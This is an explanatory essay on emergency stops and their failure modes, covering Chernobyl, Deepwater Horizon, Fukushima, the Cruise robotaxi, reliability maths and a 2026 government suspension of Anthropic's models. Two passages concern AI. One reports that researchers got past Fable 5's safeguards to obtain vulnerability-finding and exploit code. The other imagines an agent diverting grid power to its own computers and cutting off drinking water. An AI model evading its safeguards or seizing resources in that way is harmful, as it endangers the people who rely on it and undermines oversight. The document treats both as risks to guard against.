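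The rods also took 18 seconds to travel all the way in, because they had to push through water in narrow channels. At their speed of about 0.4 metres per second, the displacers needed roughly three seconds to fill the bottom 1.25 metres. That matches the interval between the press of the button and the first alarms, although the timing alone cannot prove the cause.

In most operating conditions the button would still have reduced power, because enough rods were already partly inserted for their absorbers to take effect at once. Operators measured this reserve in equivalent rods in the core. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, includes a Soviet commission's calculations of the emergency system's effect at different reserves. With about 30 rods in reserve, the system strongly reduced reactivity. With 15, the minimum the rules allowed, it had only a modest effect in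 the first six seconds. With 7, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The operators had let the reserve fall below the minimum of 15 while preparing to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat but could not get the reactor back above 200, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To keep the reaction going, they had raised almost all the rods. A computer some 50 metres from the control desk calculated the reserve, taking 10 to 15 minutes each time. The staff knew about the minimum, but they thought it was meant to help them balance power across a large core and did not know that the emergency button depended on it.

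Keeping to the rule might not have been enough either. Power can multiply within a fraction of a second once reactivity exceeds a threshold called the delayed neutron fraction. Later calculations indicated that turning all the water in the core to steam would have added about five times that much reactivity. The rods, starting from the permitted minimum, removed less than the threshold amount in their first six seconds. The designers had calculated that a core without water would shut itself down, so they had not considered how to stop the reactor after a leak. They had also preferred to reduce power gradually rather than shut down abruptly, because these plants supplied a large share of their grids' electricity.

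#### The warning from Ignalina

Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, about two and a half years before the accident. It appeared in start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and, according to the Soviet commission, at Chernobyl Unit 4. The project's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown after a fall in power could add reactivity, and that a closer analysis would probably find other dangerous situations.

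The chief design engineer informed the other plants and said he would change the design. He also recommended that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods. Neither the change nor the limit took effect before the accident. The commission found that the limit would have been too loose, since operators could have followed it with a reserve of only three to five rods. The IAEA attributed the inaction to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, though they later did in almost every detail.

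#### Did the button cause the explosion?

The IAEA's first report, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators. INSAG-7 put more weight on the design but left open what started the surge. Boiling may have increased as the pumps slowed, and the rods then probably made things decisively worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, went further in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the automatic controls had coped with the slowing pumps and that power had not risen before the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in clearing the staff, but he based this claim on a power graph that the IAEA had received in 1986.

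If he was right, the stop caused the accident, but if boiling started it, the stop came too late and made it worse. Either way, a system that needed 18 seconds could not control a surge that took only a few.

The explosions destroyed the core and ended the chain reaction, but left hot, radioactive fuel behind. At other RBMK plants, engineers reset the rods so that they stayed 1.2 metres inside the core even at their highest position. They also added permanent absorbers and later installed an emergency system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds.

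### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

The stopping device on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed through which the drillpipe passed. It had several backups, and the crew managed to use some of it. On the evening of 20 April 2010, they were preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that a production facility could take over later. Staff had misread a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. If the cement had not sealed it, the blowout preventer was their remaining protection.

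The preventer could close rubber seals or rams around the pipe. For emergencies it had a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the pipe and then seal the whole opening. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 p.m. The flow had already reached the rig when the crew closed a ring-shaped seal at about 9:43. The seal leaked, probably because the flow had worn away its rubber. At about 9:47 the crew closed one or more pipe rams, which sealed the well. But gas already above the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came two minutes later.

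Between 9:52 and 9:56 a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the shear ram and released the rig from the well. It had no apparent effect, probably because the explosion had severed the cables that carried its signal down from the rig.

#### Two faults that cancelled out

The designers had allowed for this with a "deadman" system on the preventer, which would close the shear ram by itself if it lost three things at once: power and communication from the rig, communication between its two control units, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The control units, known as the blue pod and the yellow pod, each contained two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to complete the job.

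The blue pod was dead because faulty wiring had drained its main battery. The yellow pod had a faulty valve. Either of the valve's two coils should have been able to open it alone, but someone had wired them to work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both on. Another battery had probably run down and disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve. If a technician had replaced that battery without noticing the wiring, the yellow pod would have failed too.

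#### The buckled pipe

The Board therefore concluded that the shear ram did fire that night. It failed to seal the well because the drillpipe had bent off-centre, leaving part of it outside the blades' reach, and the ram closed only partway. Mufson (2014) reported in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* that the blades punctured the pipe and let oil escape through it.

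The Board attributes the bend to effective compression. Closing the pipe rams sealed the space around the pipe, and pressure inside the pipe rose far above the pressure outside. No real pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves, the wall on the outside of the curve is longer than the wall on the inside, so the internal pressure has more area to push against on that side and bends the pipe further. A large enough difference in pressure can buckle a pipe even if nothing is pressing on its ends. If this is right, the crew disabled the part of the preventer they needed next when they sealed the well with the pipe rams.

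The Board considered two other causes. Oil and gas rushing up the well would have dragged on the pipe, but not hard enough to buckle it without the pressure effect. Equipment above the preventer might also have come down on the pipe after the explosion. That could have buckled the pipe only if the closed rams gripped it firmly enough to hold about 178,000 pounds, but anecdotal field reports suggest a grip of 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The Board thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, because neither BP nor Cameron, the manufacturer, supplied the performance data it had asked for.

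According to Drilling Contractor, other investigators knew that the pipe had buckled but assumed that this happened days into the blowout. Offshore's *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board* (2014) added that other assessments had also put the firing of the shear ram days later. The timing affects what rig owners should fix. If the ram did not fire on the night, better wiring and batteries might have closed it while the pipe was still straight. If the Board is right, a preventer with no electrical faults would have failed as well, and owners need a ram that can cut a pipe wherever it lies. The physical evidence does not settle the date, but the Board's account explains both the bend and the ram's partial closure with events known to have happened that evening.

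Every week, the crew tested the parts used in daily drilling. Nobody had an effective way to test the deadman system, and neither US regulations nor industry guidance required a test. The manufacturer's acceptance test would have caught the wiring faults. For most of the drilling, the crew had also used pipe wider than the ram's published cutting limit, although the pipe in the preventer on 20 April was within it.

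Regulators and the industry later called for function tests of deadman systems, but the Board warned that faults like these could still go undetected. One likely reason is that the ram can close in a test when only one of the four computers works, so the other three may have faults that the test doesn't reveal. A test with a straight pipe, or with no pipe, would not have shown what happened when the pipe buckled.

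The blowout killed eleven people. The rig sank two days later, and the well flowed for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. Engineers stopped the flow by fitting new valves on top of the failed ones.

### Testing a stop under load

All these stops relied on something that the emergency had taken away or altered. Sometimes a diagram would have shown the problem. The designers of Deepwater Horizon could see from the cable layout that an explosion on the rig might cut off the button, so they added a deadman. Tracing the dependencies of Facebook's repair tools could have shown that the tools depended on the name servers.

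Physical links between safety devices are harder to find than shared parts. No wire connected the pipe rams to the shear ram's blades, and a diagram of Chernobyl's emergency system would have shown rods going into the core, as they should. Adding backups doesn't necessarily help. Two shear rams of the same design might both have failed on the same bent pipe, which would be a common-cause failure even if they had separate pods, batteries and hydraulics.

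A deadman device deals with lost commands by acting when a signal stops arriving. The alerter on CSX 8888, the preventer's deadman and Galaxy 15's new timer all work this way. It is hard to choose when they should act. A shear ram that fired at every brief loss of power would cut good pipe, so the rig's designers required three losses together, but an explosion that caused only two of them would have left the ram open. The alerter's safeguard instead switched it off when the engineer braked, and he had braked.

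Testing can reveal such problems if the test resembles the emergency. The weekly tests on the rig were good evidence that the crew could close a seal during normal drilling, but poor evidence that the shear ram would work in a blowout. A test that reveals a problem is still useless if nobody acts on it, as happened after Ignalina. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The operators at Chernobyl were testing an emergency measure when the reactor exploded. The Soviet commission saw nothing wrong with trying to make the conditions as realistic as possible. The test was dangerous because the people who wrote the test programme did not understand how the reactor would behave in those conditions, and because the staff changed the test on the spot and went ahead when the reactor would not reach the planned power.

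Facebook had found a safer way to test under load, using what it called "storm" drills. It deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the rest of its systems performed. Each drill shut down working equipment, but only in one part of the company's network, and engineers could bring that part back.

The drills helped on 4 October 2021, although with restarting services rather than stopping them. By the time engineers had restored the backbone, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Switching everything on at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused a surge of traffic, leading to new crashes. The engineers had practised bringing large parts of the system back, so they raised the load gradually, and the services returned without another widespread failure. Facebook is the only source for how much the drills helped,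 but its account is believable because it also admits that the company had never run a drill for losing the whole backbone, the failure that kept its engineers locked out.

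## Stops that leave the danger in place or cause harm

A shutdown can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave people in danger. A lathe is usually safe once it stops turning, but a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and operators have to keep removing that heat for years.

### Decay heat

A modern reactor's control rods end the chain reaction within seconds. But splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these keep breaking down and releasing energy at a rate that no operator can change. Engineers call this decay heat. A standard approximation is

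P(t) / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t₀ + t)^−0.2]

where P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and t₀ is the number of seconds it had been running. The second term makes the answer smaller for a reactor that ran only briefly, because fewer long-lived fragments have built up in its fuel. Engineers usually credit the formula to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, although Argonne National Laboratory noted that it doesn't seem to appear in either of the papers cited for it.

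Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. If it had run for a year before shutting down, the formula gives these figures:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 83 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 6 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 3 MW |

Published estimates of decay heat differ somewhat. The training text *Reactor Operation Summary* gives 5 to 6% at first and less than 1% after about an hour, while Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives 7% at first, 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. In both, the heat falls quickly and then very slowly, because the short-lived fragments decay first and leave the long-lived ones.

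Over the first day after shutdown, the fuel gives off as much heat as it would in about nine minutes at full power. In Unit 1, that heat would boil away about 300 tonnes of water already at boiling point. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is eventually uncovered and melts.

### Fukushima

Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when a huge earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. Their control rods went in automatically and stopped the chain reactions. When the earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, diesel generators started up as planned to run the cooling systems.

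About 50 minutes later, while Unit 1 was still producing roughly 15 megawatts, a tsunami flooded the site. The water disabled generators, the switchboards that distributed their power, the seawater cooling pumps and, at Units 1 and 2, the batteries that ran the instruments and controls. The plant had several backups, but one flood could reach nearly all of them, which made this a common-cause failure.

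Unit 1 also had a cooler that needed no pumps. Steam rose into it, condensed and ran back to the reactor by gravity. But its valves needed electricity, and its designers had made them close if the control power failed, as a fail-safe to stop steam escaping through a broken pipe. This was the wrong default for a reactor that had lost every other means of cooling.

Over the next few days the fuel melted in all three reactors. Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings. Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdowns because a single air-cooled generator, on slightly higher ground, kept working and supplied both. They had also been shut down for maintenance for months, so their fuel was producing much less heat. Two other air-cooled generators survived the flood but could not supply power because the water had ruined their switchboards.

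Cutting the power to a reactor that needs powered cooling after shutdown is close to the worst thing anyone could do to it. A plan for stopping the reactor must keep it cooled for as long as the heat lasts, using equipment that can survive whatever made the stop necessary.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, stopped, and then drove off again with her underneath.

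Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car received the command to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, about half a second too late to avoid the pedestrian. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, stopped after 1.78 seconds and started moving again at 1.83 seconds.

After a collision, the car's software either kept the car where it was or had it pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the response depended on factors such as where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over.

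The Cruise robotaxi was acting on poor information. In the last two seconds before the impact, it recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, and by the time of the impact she was so close that the car's own body partly hid her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the software also had the car's location wrong and failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

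The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet, according to Luu, a writer who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024), the law firm's half of the investigation. It stopped sooner only because one wheel was spinning against her leg. The software registered the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a broken sensor and slowed the car to a halt with a tyre on her leg. Firefighters needed heavy rescue tools to free her.

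The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the term means only that the vehicle is stopped and stable, not that the risk is as low as it could be. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, since another driver may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. Cruise also had a particular reason to keep lanes clear, because its cars had obstructed emergency crews and the city had complained. But waiting a minute in the lane would usually have caused only some congestion, whereas moving with someone under the car could kill her.

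The wait could have been much shorter than a minute. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and saw that it was already pulling over. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the remote staff's approval before it moved again, since it had recent evidence that it might have hit a pedestrian. This seems right, although the rule relies on a working data connection and on staff who look at the right camera.

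The technical investigators found no failed hardware or software, so testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the problem. The problem was in the specification, which let the car leave a safe position without anyone checking what was underneath it. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car where it was.

Stopping the rest of the fleet took longer. By Luu's account, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, and safety and engineering staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive and the chief operating officer said no, and other cars continued to use the same rule for three weeks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

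### Shutting down a process plant in order

As in a nuclear reactor, the material in a chemical plant can keep producing heat after the machinery stops. In a simple case, two chemicals react in a vessel and give off heat. A pump feeds one of them in, a stirrer mixes them, and cooling water carries the heat away. Cutting all power stops the feed, but it also stops the stirrer and the cooling while the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting.

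If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

(unreacted mass × heat released per kilogram) / (total mass × specific heat)

where the specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Suppose the vessel holds 10,000 kg of liquid with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules, and the unreacted chemical will release 1,000 kilojoules per kilogram. With 1,000 kg unreacted, the mixture warms by 50°C. With 4,000 kg, it warms by 200°C, which would probably boil the liquid and might burst the vessel. The heating also speeds itself up, since many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C. This is a runaway reaction.

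Operators therefore shut such a vessel down in sequence. They stop the feed first and keep the stirrer and cooling running until the remaining chemical has reacted. Then they lower the pressure, and finally they switch off the pumps. The formula also suggests that a sudden stop is less dangerous if operators always feed the chemical in slowly enough for it to react as it arrives, because the vessel then holds little unreacted chemical when the power fails.

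Perez describes a series of layers that protect a plant, starting with someone responding to an alarm and continuing with an automatic shutdown system, relief valves and physical containment. Attackers can target the automatic system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered the controllers' fail-safe design, which shut the plant down.

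American law allows for shutdowns that need to happen in sequence. When a federal court halts work that puts employees in imminent danger, its order must let the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner", so the people needed for the shutdown can stay on site despite the danger.

A stop that is physically harmless can still do economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the blowout gave companies and regulators reason to be more careful, but some rigs that had left the Gulf did not come back as soon as the ban ended.

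### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 had no such provision for an orderly stop. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable AI model on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems against attack.

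Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the government sent Anthropic a directive. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

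A stop can target a group of users only if records show who belongs to it. Recording everyone's nationality in advance would have allowed a narrower stop, but it would have required checking the identity documents of a very large number of people to prepare for an order that might never come.

Fable 5 was still replying more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. At 9:59 the script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model.

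#### Whether the stop removed the danger

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

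Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the stop left the reported capability in place, because the model users were told to switch to had it too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government published no technical case. The government might have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities that only the new models had. In that case, taking those models offline reduced the risk while engineers worked on a fix.

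The order also cut off organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. In its statements, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but reported no accident or successful attack resulting from it. This is weak evidence that withdrawing an AI model is harmless, because the two models had been out for only three days and few customers could have built much around them. The same order might do far more damage after two years, if hospitals or banks relied on the model.

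#### The return in stages

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day and was due to return later to the cloud services that resell it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

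Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. By the company's figures, it stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Perez compares this kind of return to the return of a grounded airliner. US regulators set no date for the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again and required corrections to each aircraft before its next flight.

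### Falling back to a weaker system

People who depend on a machine may need a replacement the moment it stops. Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a country's electricity supply and diverts power to its own computers, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and the water takes days to return. The agent is invented, but water supplies that rely on desalination are vulnerable. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

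One remedy is to prepare a fallback, a weaker but better understood system that takes over when the main one stops. It could be an older AI model, ordinary software or people working by hand. Hospitals similarly keep generators for power cuts.

A company might use an advanced AI model to watch its network for intruders, and the model's developer might then find signs that copies of it are helping to plan an attack. If the developer and the company have prepared a fallback, the developer sends the company's requests to an older model, using instructions they have already adapted and tested for it. The company calls in human analysts to cover what the older model is likely to miss. Once the developer has found and fixed the problem, it moves the work back to the advanced model.

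In June 2026, users of Fable 5 had only a manual fallback. Opus 4.8 was still available, but Willison's script didn't switch to it, so the request failed and someone had to read the error message and change the program. Since Fable 5 returned, when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The same mechanism could presumably handle a complete withdrawal if Opus 4.8 had enough computing capacity for everyone at once.

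That capacity is one of the main costs. Developers would have to keep old models ready to run and hold computers in reserve for a sudden rush of users. Customers would have to adapt their software to two models and accept worse results while using the fallback. But stopping would become cheaper, which lowers the probability of harm at which a stop is worthwhile. If a fallback cuts the cost of a stop from $10 million to $2 million, and the stop would prevent a $1 billion loss, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the fallback costs $1 million a year to maintain, the savings alone would cover it if the company stops the system more than once every eight years. A company that stopped less often would be paying mainly for safety, and much of that benefit would go to other people, which is the argument for requiring fallbacks.

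The older model may also share the newer one's fault. Two models from the same developer may have learned from much of the same data, and they may run in the same data centre. A fallback that uses no AI avoids faults learned from shared data, but it is likely to be slower and to need more staff.

Fallbacks also decay when nobody uses them. Customers change their software, developers retire old models, and the people who knew the manual procedure leave. If a change breaks the fallback once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test, a fallback tested once a year would be broken more than a fifth of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 2%.

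A company can easily test the older model by sending it a small share of everyday requests and comparing the answers. Maintaining human skill is harder. Analysts who have spent three years approving an AI system's conclusions may no longer be able to find an intruder themselves, and they may not realise it. To stay in practice, they would have to do the work without the AI every so often, which would take up some of the time the AI saves.

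## Why designers overestimate how reliable a plan is

A company that keeps an older AI model as a fallback, or a rig owner who fits a second shear ram, needs to know how much safer the backup makes the plan. Engineers often estimate this with a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of the parts and the ways they combine to calculate how often accidents will happen. The calculated accident rate tends to be too low if the analysts treat backups as independent when they are not, leave out some ways the plan can fail, or make a mistake in the analysis itself.

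### Backups that share a fault

Suppose a shutdown valve develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and a technician tests it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. The valve's probability of failure on demand is then

λT / 2 ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88%, about one demand in 114.

Two valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow alone, fail only when both are broken. If their faults are independent, the probability is

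(λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. Multiplying 0.0088 by itself gives a slightly better figure, one in 13,000, but that is wrong. Both valves are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

Now suppose that 5% of each valve's faults break the other valve too. Both may have seals from the same bad batch, or one technician may have fitted the wrong spring to each. If β is the shared proportion, the pair fails with a probability of

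((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 = 0.00053

or about one in 1,900. Only one fault in twenty is shared, but shared faults cause more than four-fifths of the pair's failures. With three valves, the first term becomes ((1 − β)λT)³ / 4, which is close to zero, and the second term stays the same.

| Identical valves | Failures if no faults are shared | Failures if 5% are shared |
|---|---|---|
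| 1 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 114 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

Because the valves share faults, the third prevents only about a sixth of the failures that two would leave, and a fourth would prevent almost none. A designer who ignored shared faults would expect the third valve to make the system about 75 times more reliable.

Testing more often helps much more. A pair of valves tested monthly fails about once in 27,000 demands, because a shared fault lasts two weeks on average instead of six months. The owner could also reduce failures without adding tests, by testing the valves six months apart rather than on the same day. If a technician who finds a fault in one valve always checks the other for it, a shared fault lasts only until the next test of either valve, and the pair fails about once in 3,600 demands. Using different technicians would also make the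 same mistake less likely to occur in both valves.

All these figures depend on an uncertain value, β. Two devices fail at once too rarely at any one plant for its staff to measure the proportion of failures that are shared, so engineers usually assume a β between about 1% and 10%, often from a checklist about how similar the devices are and who maintains them. In this example, a β of 1% gives one failure in 5,300 demands and a β of 10% gives one in 1,000. An analyst who wants a lower failure rate can get one by assuming a slightly lower β, which nobody can easily check.

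### Salem

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two circuit breakers in series. Opening either one would cut the power that held up the control rods and drop them into the reactor. On 25 February 1983, during start-up, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

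The automatic signal cut the current to a coil in each breaker, which should have released a mechanism that opened the breaker. A power cut would have had the same effect, so the design was fail-safe, but it gave no protection if the mechanism stuck. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later technical report, says the manual command used separate relays in the same breakers. These relays had a different design and worked, although the two identical automatic devices had failed together.

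The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other plants about the failure on the day it happened, in *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), and required owners of operating pressurised-water reactors to make sure their breakers worked. It did not yet know that the same thing had happened at Salem three days earlier, on 22 February, when both breakers did not respond to an automatic signal and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Because the reactor had stopped, nobody realised that the automatic system had failed, and staff restarted the reactor, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough* recounts. The NRC found that the owner recognised the first failure only on 26 February, after looking more closely at a computer printout.

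If each breaker had failed independently on 1% of demands, both would have failed together on one demand in 10,000, and on two demands in a row once in 100 million. Salem's owner had evidence against independence before the breakers failed together. The NRC and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had received reports of similar failures in which one breaker of a pair stuck and the other opened. When one breaker sticks, the obvious question is whether the other, with the same design and maintenance, is about to stick too. But the pair still did its job on each of those occasions, so it was easy to see a backup working as intended. Breakers at Salem had failed as recently as 9 January. Workers then applied an unapproved lubricant, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* suggests may have turned glue-like and helped the breakers stick.

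The NRC concluded that the two events posed no serious threat to the public because the operators had acted, but it was seriously concerned that the automatic system had failed. The reactor was at relatively low power on 25 February. At higher power, a failure to shut down can raise the pressure enough to rupture the cooling system and melt the core.

Engineers responded by adding diversity, or backups that differ in design. The automatic signal now also went to a second coil in each breaker, which opened the breaker when current flowed instead of when it stopped. The owner proposed testing each original coil every 31 days, according to Houston's NRC memo *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*. An NRC task force also recommended a separate shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting with the task force, W. Kerr asked how this would fix a failure it had blamed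 on poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, since a plant that neglects one system may neglect two. Still, different mechanisms are less likely to stick at the same time for the same reason. The NRC's 1984 rule required a separate shutdown system only at pressurised-water reactors from two other makers. Westinghouse plants instead had to install an independent way to start emergency cooling water and stop the turbine.

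Reactor shutdown systems have been very reliable since then. Researchers at the Idaho national laboratory studied the 1984 to 1995 records of Westinghouse reactors for the NRC and found no complete failure. They estimated that the automatic system would fail on about two demands in 100,000, or about five in a million with the operators as a backup. Almost all the remaining risk came from common-cause failures. The researchers calculated these estimates from the records of individual parts, because the whole system had faced too few demands to measure such low failure rates directly. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than twice in 100,000 demands, an analyst would need about 150,000 demands without a failure, and American reactors have had only several thousand automatic shutdowns.

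### Failures missing from the diagram

The Idaho researchers had the advantage of studying a system that many people had examined for decades. Analysts of a newer plan have to imagine how it might fail. They often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and branches into the faults that could cause it. They can then calculate the chance of the accident, but only from the faults they have drawn.

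Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. They showed students a tree of possible reasons a car won't start and asked what proportion of failures belonged under each branch. The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. These students should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them there.

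| Tree shown to the students | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing had been forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | 8% |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Without battery, fuel system and engine | 23% | 61% |

Most people know that a flat battery can stop a car from starting. But students shown a fault tree without the battery branch and two others assigned most of the failures to the branches they could still see. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

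Later experiments suggest why. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people are less likely to think of causes they do not see listed, and that part of the effect comes from ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone whose fault tree has no battery branch might reasonably put a flat battery under the starting system, so people had counted some of the missing failures under other branches rather than forgetting them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirmed that people who know more about the subject still make the error, but a smaller one.

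Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important. A company could therefore mislead a reviewer without writing anything false, by drawing ten branches for a hazard it controls well and one for a hazard it barely understands.

The omission is more serious in a real risk assessment, because most fault trees have no branch for "all other problems", so any failure left off the tree counts as impossible. An analyst could have had accurate figures for every battery and valve in Deepwater Horizon's deadman system and still missed the buckled pipe. The flood at Fukushima disabled equipment that would have appeared as several layers of protection in a fault tree that treated each breakdown as separate.

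Reviewers can use incident records to partly check whether the tree leaves out causes of failure. If they collect 50 failures that the analysts did not use, all from similar machines, and the tree includes the causes of only 40, they have reason to increase the calculated risk by at least a quarter. This check works poorly for new technology, which has few past failures to compare, and most plans for stopping AI are new.

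### Mistakes in the analysis itself

Even a complete diagram can lead to a wrong answer if the analysts misunderstand how the machine works. This is model error, a mistake in the analysis as opposed to the bad luck that the analysis allows for. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much it can matter when the calculated risk is very small. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the analysis is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not. Then

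P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of the accident if the analysis is sound. That is the only figure in the formula that the analysis itself provides.

Suppose the analysts calculate a risk of one in a million. There is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and if they have, the true risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

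which is eleven times the stated risk. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, since ten-elevenths of the risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong. If the analysts had calculated one in a billion instead, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

An allowance of one in 1,000 for serious mistakes seems reasonable. Ord and his colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of administrations, even though they know a patient could die. Researchers and hospital staff are not very similar to safety engineers, but it would be surprising if engineers were hundreds of times more careful.

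The paper divides errors in an analysis into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made an error in their model. They understood nuclear physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

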